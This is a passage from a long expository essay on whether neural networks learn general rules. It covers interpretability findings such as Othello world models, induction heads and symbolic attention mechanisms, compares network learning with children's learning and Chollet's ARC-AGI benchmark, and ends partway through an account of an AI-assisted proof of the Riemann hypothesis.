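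Xu and colleagues proposed showing the model every combination, rather than hiding some, and asking it for the rule. In their task, a string of four letters determines a picture of 16 cells. Each position has two possible letters, so there are 16 strings, and each letter in a string controls its own four cells. The model sees all 16 strings with their pictures and has to write a program that produces the pictures from the strings.

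A program that captured the task's structure would need eight facts, each linking a different letter to four cells, for a total size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that listed all 16 examples would link four letters to 16 cells in each example, for a size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Xu and colleagues gave the first program a score of 100 and the second a 0, and deducted points for wrong pictures.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, had an average score of 96 when each letter controlled a row of the picture, 57 for a square block, 27 for a column and less than 1 for scattered cells. The logic of the task is identical in all four cases, so the model depended heavily on how the picture looked as text. GPT-4o, which does not reason in writing before it answers, scored 0 on all four. When models failed, they typically listed the examples or wrote a neat, short program that was wrong.

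These models are old, and newer ones are much better at programming. The more lasting finding is that stating a rule and following it are different abilities. Xu and colleagues also showed models only eight of the 16 examples and asked them to predict other pictures. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87% of these predictions right when the letters controlled blocks, but scored only 2 out of 100 for its programs. People also often follow rules they can't state. Most native English speakers put "big red ball" in the right order without having noticed that there is a rule.

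## What is found inside trained networks

A correct answer on a test can come from a general rule, a memory or a shortcut, and it is often hard to tell which from the answer alone. But researchers can record and change the activity of every unit in a trained network, which nobody can do with a human brain.

Marcus expected that networks would not operate on variables unless someone built in the machinery, and the 2017 objection from logic was that they would learn percepts but not concepts. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that picked up the surface of a conversation without a model of the world. If researchers find operations on variables, concepts or a world model in a network that nobody designed to have them, the corresponding prediction was wrong, at least for that network.

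### Reading activity and changing it

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For example, a researcher records a network's activity on thousands of chess positions, labels each recording with whether the white king is in check, trains the probe on most of the recordings and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activity contains information about check.

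Recovering information from a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b. One hidden unit passes on a, another passes on b, and the output unit reads only the unit carrying a. A probe can recover b perfectly, although b has no effect on the output. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* cites experiments in which probes recovered properties that had nothing to do with a network's task. A powerful probe can also compute a property from cruder information in the network.

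To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. In the example, changing the unit that carries a affects the output, but changing the unit that carries b does not. In a real network, they may edit the activity until a probe's output changes, copy in activity from a run on another input (*patching*), or switch off some components (*ablation*). Ablation needs a control because damage to almost any part of a network can make it perform worse.

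### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the colour of the discs all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network was small, with 25.3 million parameters according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Its only input was the list of moves, with an arbitrary code for each of the 60 playable squares. The input did not indicate that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours.

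After training, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that began with one particular opening, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy was wrong 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time when it read the seventh layer of the trained network, and about 26% of the time on a network with random weights. Some of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from information about the moves that even an untrained network passes on.

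For the intervention, they picked a square and used gradient descent to adjust the network's activity, with the weights fixed, until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They had to repeat this in several layers because later layers partly restored the original colour. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves that were included and legal moves that were missed. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

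The best evidence comes from 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen anything like these boards, so it must work out legal moves from something that functions as a board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and that a weighted sum can read this off. Li and colleagues had probed for black and white instead. Their weighted-sum probes were wrong over 20% of the time, so they thought the network stored the board in a complicated way. A disc is black if it is mine and I'm playing black, or if it is yours and I'm playing white. This is essentially the either-but-not-both problem that a single-layer perceptron can't solve, so a probe for "black"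 needs a hidden layer.

A failed search for a concept is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks it, because the network may use different categories from the researcher's. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) has since used probes based on Smolensky's binding scheme to look for common structure among the squares.

### The circuit that continues a pattern

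Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, each of which looks up earlier tokens separately. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, split into the tokens "Durs" and "leys", and the network has just read "Durs" again.

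1. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "leys" therefore carries a mark that means "comes after Durs".
2. A head in a later layer, the *induction head*, looks for a position with that mark and finds "leys".
3. The induction head makes "leys" more likely as the next token.

The same steps work for any two tokens, including ones that have never appeared side by side. In effect, the circuit applies a rule about variables: whatever came after x last time will come after x again. The network learned this rule without anyone programming it in, and it is close to the kind of rule that Marcus's copying network failed to learn.

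Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a network predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It jumped to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, networks got much better at completing "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

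Induction heads and in-context learning could appear at the same time because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the networks' design. The induction circuit needs two layers, and networks with only one layer never learned much from context. When the researchers altered one-layer networks so that each token's key also contained some of the previous token's key, they did. In small networks made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run such experiments on their largest models.

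Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples, then had to label a new string of letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, like XHXH, or "Bar" if it was random. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly each attended to the right place in repeated random text, then replaced the output of the top-ranked heads with an average.

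| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| 1%, chosen at random | 85.9% |
| 1%, the strongest induction heads | 59.7% |
| 3%, chosen at random | 79.7% |
| 3%, the strongest induction heads | 51.5% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the model could hardly do the task without about 30 of its heads. Crosbie and Shutova also tried keeping the heads but stopping them from attending to whatever had followed earlier matches. Accuracy fell nearly as far, to 65.3% and 58.7%, which shows that the model relied on the matching itself. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a later version of the model lost the ability to detect such patterns after just over three heads were removed.

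Induction heads also match items that are similar but not identical. In another task, the label depended on the categories of a pair of words, such as a fruit and an animal, and neither word appeared in the examples. Removing the top 3% of induction heads lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 98.3%.

### Steps that resemble symbols

An induction head handles any token, but it still depends on finding an earlier token like the current one. A more abstract rule would be "the third item is the same as the first", whatever the items are. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) investigates how language models follow such rules. Its main test used random tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB. For example, after "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", a model that reads "ks ixe"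 should answer "ks". Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of these right after two examples.

Yang and colleagues proposed that the model does this in three steps. Heads in early layers replace each token with its role in the pattern, such as A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict the next role from the earlier examples. Heads in later layers then look up which token has that role in the current example.

Patching can distinguish heads that carry a token from heads that carry its role. For example, one prompt follows the pattern ABA and ends in "ks ixe", and another follows ABB and ends in "ixe ks". The answer to both is "ks", which repeats the first item in the ABA prompt and the second item in the ABB prompt. Researchers can copy the activity of some heads from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If those heads carry the token "ks", the answer won't change. If they carry the instruction "repeat the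 second item", the model's answer should move towards "ixe".

The model's answer did shift towards "ixe", and the heads responsible were in the early and middle layers, as proposed. At the most effective places, patching a single layer multiplied the odds of the new answer relative to the old one by roughly four. When Yang and colleagues removed the heads for any one of the three steps, strongest first, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing other heads had the same effect only when they removed nearly all of the model's 5,120.

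They also trained a probe on the output of these heads to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens, then tested it with entirely different tokens. It was right more than 98% of the time. The roles are thus largely independent of the tokens that fill them, although the heads' output retains some information about those tokens.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced the same three steps in three families of models and found larger effects. Patching between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% when the prompt had no examples and from 17% to 88% when it had one. Wessel could even move activity from the middle step between prompts that had no tokens in common.

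In Yang and colleagues' comparison of 13 models, all the recent ones had the three kinds of head and performed almost perfectly. The four versions of GPT-2 did poorly and showed no robust sign of the first step. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest successful model has 2 billion, so the difference probably comes more from training than from size. Either way, the basic transformer design doesn't guarantee these mechanisms.

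The design does help, because a transformer's keys are separate from the content they retrieve, much as a variable's name is separate from its value. Designers supplied this separation, and training produced the roles and the rules for using them.

Yang and colleagues think both sides of the old debate were partly right. They think Marcus was wrong that people would have to build in symbols, but Fodor and Pylyshyn may have been right that abstract reasoning needs them in some form. That seems fair for these simple tasks. The attention heads found in verbal analogies, such as pairs of opposites, overlapped little with those for ABA, so the model appears to have several versions of the mechanism instead of one for all tasks.

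These experiments also don't show how a model represents who loves whom. Yang and colleagues assume that it connects roles to tokens by a method that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt described in 2024, in which a model adds the same tag to two things that belong together. If Ana lives in Lima and Ben in Oslo, Ana and Lima get one tag and Ben and Oslo another. But *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* points out that the sentences in that experiment made no sense with subject and object swapped, since a city can't live in a person. The experiment therefore didn't test the case that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn, in which both orders make sense.

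### Fractured and tangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the output of any hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture, which makes it easy to see what the unit contributes.

The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from 15 variations at a time. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to reproduce the skull. The two images look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing one particular weight opens or closes the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only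 in the final output, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation *fractured* and *entangled*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do a job that one could do, such as drawing both halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at learning and at handling unfamiliar material.

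The skull is a vivid example but weak evidence about large models. A network trained to draw only one picture gains nothing from a general representation of symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on very many skulls might produce one. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the problem, since Picbreeder's own algorithm also produced bloated networks when it was given a fixed target picture and no human guidance.

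They also cite GPT-3, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training may have hidden the fracture without repairing it. That is possible, but if a fractured network can either pass or fail the test, test scores can't show whether a network is fractured, and researchers have to examine its internal representations.

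Studies of trained networks have found some of what Kumar and colleagues expect. A 2024 analysis of the Othello network found that it updates its board using many local rules. One of them applies only when a disc has just landed on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, although the actual rule of Othello is the same for every square and direction. The network's board nonetheless works even in impossible positions. Similarly, when Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59, it relied partly on a rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 comes to about 92.

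Whether a patchwork causes errors depends on how much of the world the training covers. The model trained on 20 million games made almost no errors. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it was also excellent at predicting the next turn. But the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads, and when they forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.

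Circuits can also be narrow. Griffiths and colleagues describe one that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It stops working after small changes in grammar, though its components, including induction heads, appear in other circuits.

A network may also have a good representation but fail to use it. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* describes a transformer trained on problems that combined several hidden variables. A probe could recover the variables from the transformer's activity, but the transformer failed on new kinds of combination until researchers added a second network that received the recovered variables directly. The survey compares this to a child who has an ability but doesn't show it on a test. It also argues that systematic behaviour doesn't prove systematic representation, and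 the Othello network's local rules are a good illustration.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition of understanding that allows for such mixed cases. A system understands a property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects to the thing in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. Under this definition, understanding comes in degrees, and a system that has only memorised its data has none.

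Freeborn argues that deep networks often understand by this standard, but that their understanding is fractured. They divide a subject in unnatural ways and rely on many locally reliable pieces where a scientist would want a few general principles. In one of Freeborn's examples, a network learns the shape of a smooth landscape that a short formula describes. It fits the landscape closely with many flat patches, but nothing in the network corresponds to the terms of the formula.

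The definition is deliberately undemanding, and people who think understanding requires general principles will reject it. But it describes the Othello network better than either "it understands the game" or "it has only memorised correlations".

### How general are they?

Networks do form concepts that nobody designed. The results of intervening on the Othello network's internal board and on the ABA patterns are hard to explain otherwise, and they contradict the critics' stronger predictions. Some of these concepts are much more general than others. Induction heads work on any token, and the Othello network's internal board works even for positions that can't occur, but the rules that update that board are narrow, and the taxi network's map includes roads that can't exist.

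Researchers have mostly inspected small networks and simple tasks, and they tend to find the concepts they thought to look for. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* reports that transformers succeed at symbol processing in a way critics had ruled out for decades, but also have significant limitations. It is too early to say which of these will be typical of much larger models.

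The order of events favours the extreme connectionist hypothesis. GPT-3 could learn from context in 2020, two years before Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might explain most of this ability. Its developers did not need to know about induction heads to train it. People have learned something about how networks think by inspecting them, but so far mostly after the networks already worked.

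## Comparisons with how people learn

Networks can learn general rules, but they usually need far more experience than a person would. Some cognitive scientists take this as a sign that people learn differently, and that machines will have to learn the way people do in order to think like them. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known case for this view. A journal published the paper the next year with replies from other researchers.

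They contrasted recognising patterns with building models. A learner that recognises patterns looks for features that predict a label or a reward. A learner that builds models works out how the world produces what it sees, then uses the model to explain, imagine and plan. Lake and colleagues thought human learning is mostly model building, and that it depends on five things the networks of 2016 largely lacked:

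- Intuitive physics. By the age of two months, babies expect objects to go on existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other.
- Intuitive psychology. Babies expect others to have goals. If one person blocks another's way to a box, that looks like hindering, but if the box contains something dangerous, the same movement is a way of helping. A learner that relied on visual cues would need a new exception for every such twist.
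- Causal models. Someone who learns a new letter learns how a pen makes it as well as what it looks like.
- Compositionality. A Segway is easy to grasp for anyone who already knows about wheels, platforms and handlebars.
- Learning to learn. Practice at earlier tasks makes new ones quicker to pick up.

They left open whether these abilities are innate. Their claim was that people have them by the time they meet a new task.

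### Frostbite and unfamiliar letters

Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo and has to get inside before time runs out. DeepMind's 2015 network trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, and still scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. An improved version reached 83% of the gamer's score with the same amount of play, but only 19% after 116 hours, and it was hardly better than random play after two.

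Two of Lake's co-authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game themselves. Within 20 minutes they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the gamer's average of 4,335. These were single sessions by two people with a stake in the result, but nobody doubts that people learn such games in minutes. A competent player can also switch goals immediately, for example to getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

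MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned its own model of each game and used it to plan. It did far better at Frostbite than earlier networks, scoring over 630,000 points, about 145 times the gamer's average. But it trained on 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play. EfficientZero, a 2021 variant that needed far less training, beat the human benchmark on the median Atari game after two hours of play, but it scored only about 300 points at Frostbite.

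So the 924 hours were a fact about how one network learned, and they didn't limit how well a network could eventually play. Most differences between how networks and people learn likewise don't limit what networks can come to do. They become a limit only where experience is scarce, as with a disease that only forty people have ever had, because nobody can supply a network with ten years' worth of cases.

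The other test used handwritten letters from unfamiliar alphabets. People saw one example of a new letter and had to pick out another drawing of it. They were wrong about 4% of the time, while convolutional networks trained on five other alphabets were wrong 23% of the time. Lake's program, which represented each letter as a series of pen strokes, did about as well as people.

A network called the attentive recurrent comparator got the error down to 1.5% in 2017, after training on more alphabets. But people who learn a letter can also draw it, split it into strokes and invent other letters in the same style. In a 2019 progress report, Lake and two colleagues complained that researchers had worked mostly on recognition and neglected these other abilities.

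### Should people build the knowledge in?

The obvious objection is that the human players weren't beginners. They had spent decades among solid objects and had probably played other games. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people never start from scratch, so machines shouldn't either. Researchers still disagreed about where machines should get that prior knowledge.

Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind replied in the commentary *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves*. They accepted the list of ingredients but wanted to add autonomy, meaning that a system should build its own models of the world with as little hand-engineering as possible. They reasoned that somebody could write down the physics of ice floes, but that no ready-made model exists for most of the real world. In the same issue, James McClelland and three colleagues argued that deep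 networks could learn to build on earlier knowledge, and that a commitment to compositional representations has drawbacks of its own.

In a 2020 handbook chapter, McClelland and Botvinick went further and said that human brains *are* deep neural networks. If that is right, quick learning in people is hardly evidence that deep networks must learn slowly. Lake and colleagues had similarly conceded that any theory of learning must ultimately fit the brain's own networks. But this reply defends deep networks in general, while Lake and colleagues' doubts were about gradient descent in a network whose design stays fixed. They suspected that this method might never find the right representations "regardless of how much training data are available".

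The evidence since then mostly favours the DeepMind reply on that narrower question. The video network V-JEPA learned some intuitive physics by prediction alone, and Lake himself later helped to show that a standard transformer can learn to combine words by rule, given suitable training. Neither required anyone to program in a theory of objects or a grammar, but both took a lot of training, so the question of efficiency remained.

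### A child's words and a model's words

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At 5 million a year, a person has heard 100 million words by age 20. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about a trillion words, or 10,000 times as many as the 20-year-old has heard. The Qwen3 models of 2025 trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or some 27 trillion words, which would take over 5 million years to hear at 5 million words a year.

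This comparison leaves out everything a child sees, which LeCun estimates at about 10¹⁴ bytes by age four. He assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that each of the million or so fibres in each optic nerve carries one byte a second, which gives 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes. At four bytes a token, Qwen3's text also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, so by this count the child has received about as much data as the model.

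Sight can't be the whole explanation, however, because blind children learn to talk too. A fairer defence of the models is that much of their training text covers things no child knows, such as contract law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages. To find out how much text a network needs to learn what children learn about language, researchers have to train one on about as much language as a child encounters.

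The BabyLM challenge is an annual contest that started in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and in 2026 they can also mix English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) adds that a model may go through the text up to ten times, with no limit on computation.

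One of the tests uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The 2024 winner, which was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks, got about 86% of the pairs right after training on 100 million words and 81% after 10 million. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time. On a test of everyday knowledge, where guessing gets 50%, the same model scored only about 58% even after training on 100 million words. Models seem to need surprisingly little text to learn grammar, but much more text, or some other kind of experience, to learn common sense.

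In the 2025 contest, many entrants again ordered the texts from easy to hard, as parents might, but changes to the network's design or its training task worked better. The winner among models trained on 10 million words learned by filling in blanks, and its training method adjusted which words to hide as training went on.

The organisers also hope to learn why children learn language so efficiently. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) lists possible reasons, including what children see while hearing speech, conversation and innate biases about language. Visual input has been disappointing so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry that year made good use of pictures. It also found that models trained with more computation did better even when the text was limited, so extra computation partly makes up for the shortage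 of text.

### Through one child's eyes

A more literal test uses recordings from a camera on a child's head. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) describes the data, including 194 hours of video from a child known as S, who wore the camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 30 months.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and two colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of this video and what adults were saying in it. The footage covered about 1% of the child's waking life in that period. One part of the network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the lists for a frame and an utterance more alike if they came from the same moment and less alike if they didn't. If "ball" is often said when a ball is in view, the word's list gradually becomes more like the lists for pictures of balls.

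The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames from the child's video. It chose the right frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, got 67% on the same test. The child's-view network did much worse with photographs of objects on a plain background, scoring about 35%, so many of its words were still tied to S's own house and toys.

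The result weakens the claim that a child must be born with special knowledge to begin learning names for things. Names for visible things are the easy part of language, however, and words like "tomorrow" and "because" don't refer to anything a camera can record. The training was also unlike childhood. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* that earlier networks went through the shuffled recordings hundreds of times. Their own network saw the video once, in order, and replayed stored moments along the way, much as the hippocampus is thought to do. It came substantially closer to the performance of shuffled training than other methods that learn from a continuous stream.

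Vong and Lake have since repeated the work with all three children in the collection. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data, and networks learned words from each child's recordings. Some built-in knowledge still helps. In *Objects Before Words* (2026), Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues gave such a network a bias towards tracking objects and gained 2.6 percentage points over the 2024 design. That is a modest gain from an ingredient that Lake and colleagues had put first on their list, although a better way of adding it might help more.

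### What evolution contributed

Defenders of networks also reply that evolution did most of a child's training in advance. On this view, training on a trillion words of text should be compared with a few hundred million years of evolution plus one childhood.

This argument is partly right, but evolution can't have passed on much data. The human genome holds at most 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 450 times as much. Genes don't encode words, and what they do encode has to be compact, perhaps a wiring plan, a learning rule, some drives such as curiosity and a few expectations about objects and faces. In that respect, evolution is more like designing the transformer than training it.

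The reply therefore explains why children learn quickly, but it does not refute Lake and colleagues' main point, which was that the starting point matters. It should also encourage engineers, because if a recipe that fits into 750 megabytes can produce a learner that needs only 100 million words, today's methods are probably far from the limit. But gradient descent finds only the weights, so someone would still have to find the recipe.

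### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made efficiency the very definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Skill at a particular task tells us little, he argued, because a developer can buy it with enough training data or enough hand-written knowledge. Intelligence is how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, and what it experiences, into skill at new tasks. Leaving out several refinements, his formula for a task that two systems learn equally well is

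efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. If two people start out equally ignorant of chess and reach the same level, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the faster learner is the more intelligent. Chollet defined the quantities in terms of the shortest program that solves a problem, which nobody can calculate in general. The formula is mainly useful as a reminder of what a test has to control.

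His own test, now called ARC-AGI, is meant to control both terms in the denominator. The puzzles require only "core knowledge" such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goals, which psychologists think almost everyone has from early childhood. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on other puzzles doesn't reveal the answer. The solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

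Here is a much simpler puzzle of the same sort. The letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow squares, the dots stand for empty squares, and a slash separates the rows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R R . / . . B / . . . | R R . / . . R / . . . |
| Example 2 | G . . / . Y Y / . . Y | Y . . / . Y Y / . . Y |
| Test | B . R / B . R / B . . | ? |

1. In the first example, a blue square turns red, which suggests the rule "turn blue into red".
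2. The second example has no blue or red in it, and yet a green square turns yellow. The rule can't be about particular colours.
3. Perhaps everything takes the colour of the top left square. That fits the first example, but in the second it would make everything green.
4. In both examples the biggest shape keeps its colour and the smaller one takes it on. The biggest shape in the test is the blue column, so the red squares turn blue and the answer is B . B / B . B / B . .

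The data contain only squares, so the solver has to see shapes in them and then compare the shapes' sizes. This puzzle is too easy, partly because "use the most common colour" would also work. Someone who stuck with the first guess would have turned the blue column red.

### The scores

ARC-AGI has three versions so far. The figures below come from ARC Prize and its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026); *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026); and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

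| Version | People | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Average 64%, panel 98% | GPT-3 in 2020: 0% | OpenAI's o3 in December 2024: 76%, at about $200 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Average 60%, panel 100% | o3: about 4% | Best contest entry in 2025: 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle. Best in 2026: 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Can complete every game | Best model at launch: 0.51% | GPT-5.6 Sol in July: 7.78%. GPT-6 Astra in September: 62.7% for $26,000, or 99.9% for $19,000 with its reasoning kept. GPT-6.2 Astra in December: 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning kept |

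A panel gets credit for a puzzle if a few of its members solve it, so a score of 100% means that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, at a cost of about $17 per puzzle. The second version combines several rules in one puzzle, which is why o3 did so badly on it. Contest entries have to run on modest hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with four graphics processors in twelve hours. It used a language model to write small programs for each puzzle, test them on the examples and revise them.

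The third version consists of the games without instructions on which Astra did so well. It comes closest to Chollet's definition because it counts actions. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as a baseline set by first-time human players. As late as the spring of 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%.

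How much of the rise is due to the models is disputed. Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's near-perfect result came from the software around it. Such software can raise scores a lot. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% on the public practice games with Claude Opus 5 inside its own agent system, compared with 30% for the model by itself, although the two figures come from different test conditions.

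Schema, a system built by Zeng and colleagues, has a model decide what the objects in a game are, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with Schema and a second try at its weakest games. Schema's approach is more or less what Lake and colleagues had recommended, a causal model made of reusable parts, but people had to design the procedure.

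Astra then did about as well on the hidden games without such a procedure, using symbolic rules it devised itself, which is what DeepMind had hoped for in its reply. Among models that carry forward only their notes, Claude Fable 5.2 now has the best score, 81.2%.

None of these scores accounts for what the models learned before the test. Chollet's formula would put the trillions of words Astra was trained on in the denominator, making its efficiency look very poor. Networks trained from scratch give a cleaner measurement. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is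 Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no network and got 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public puzzles with a search over symbolic programs that cost a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, their program scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

In the 2016 argument over Frostbite, defenders of networks complained that the human players had a lifetime of experience. Critics can now make a similar complaint about the machine, which was trained on data from the internet. Lake and colleagues' answer, that a learner isn't cheating when it brings a great deal of earlier knowledge to a new game, applies as well to Astra as it did to people. But people get that knowledge from a few years of ordinary life, and no network has yet learned to play unfamiliar games that well from so little experience.

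## What current AI systems can and cannot do

A network may become highly capable even if its initial training took a trillion words. Current systems combine a large pretrained network with reinforcement learning, long inputs, stored notes and ordinary software. Their most impressive results are in mathematics, where many critics of connectionism would least have expected them. Proofs consist of variables, quantifiers and rules, and a single bad step can invalidate everything after it. In the autumn of 2026, such systems settled several famous open problems within about two months.

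### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it by working with the company's model, Claude.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the conjecture roughly as follows. If each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, independently of the others, we could estimate how many primes there are up to any number n. The hypothesis is that this estimate is never off by much more than √n. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, a difference of 129, which is well below √1,000,000 = 1,000. Checking cases like this can't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many values of n.

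Riemann traced the errors in the estimate to the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. A zero with real part 0.5 contributes an error that grows like x^0.5, and a zero with real part 0.6 would contribute one that grows like x^0.6. At x = 10²⁰ that is the difference between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter here have a real part of exactly ½. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three steps:

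1. Number theory puts a ceiling on certain sums over primes. Throughout some very long stretches of numbers, as far out as one likes, these sums don't rise much faster than x^0.5.
2. A zero with a real part above ½ would push one of the sums through the ceiling somewhere in those stretches. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros are mirrored around ½. A zero at 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6, so there are none on the left either.

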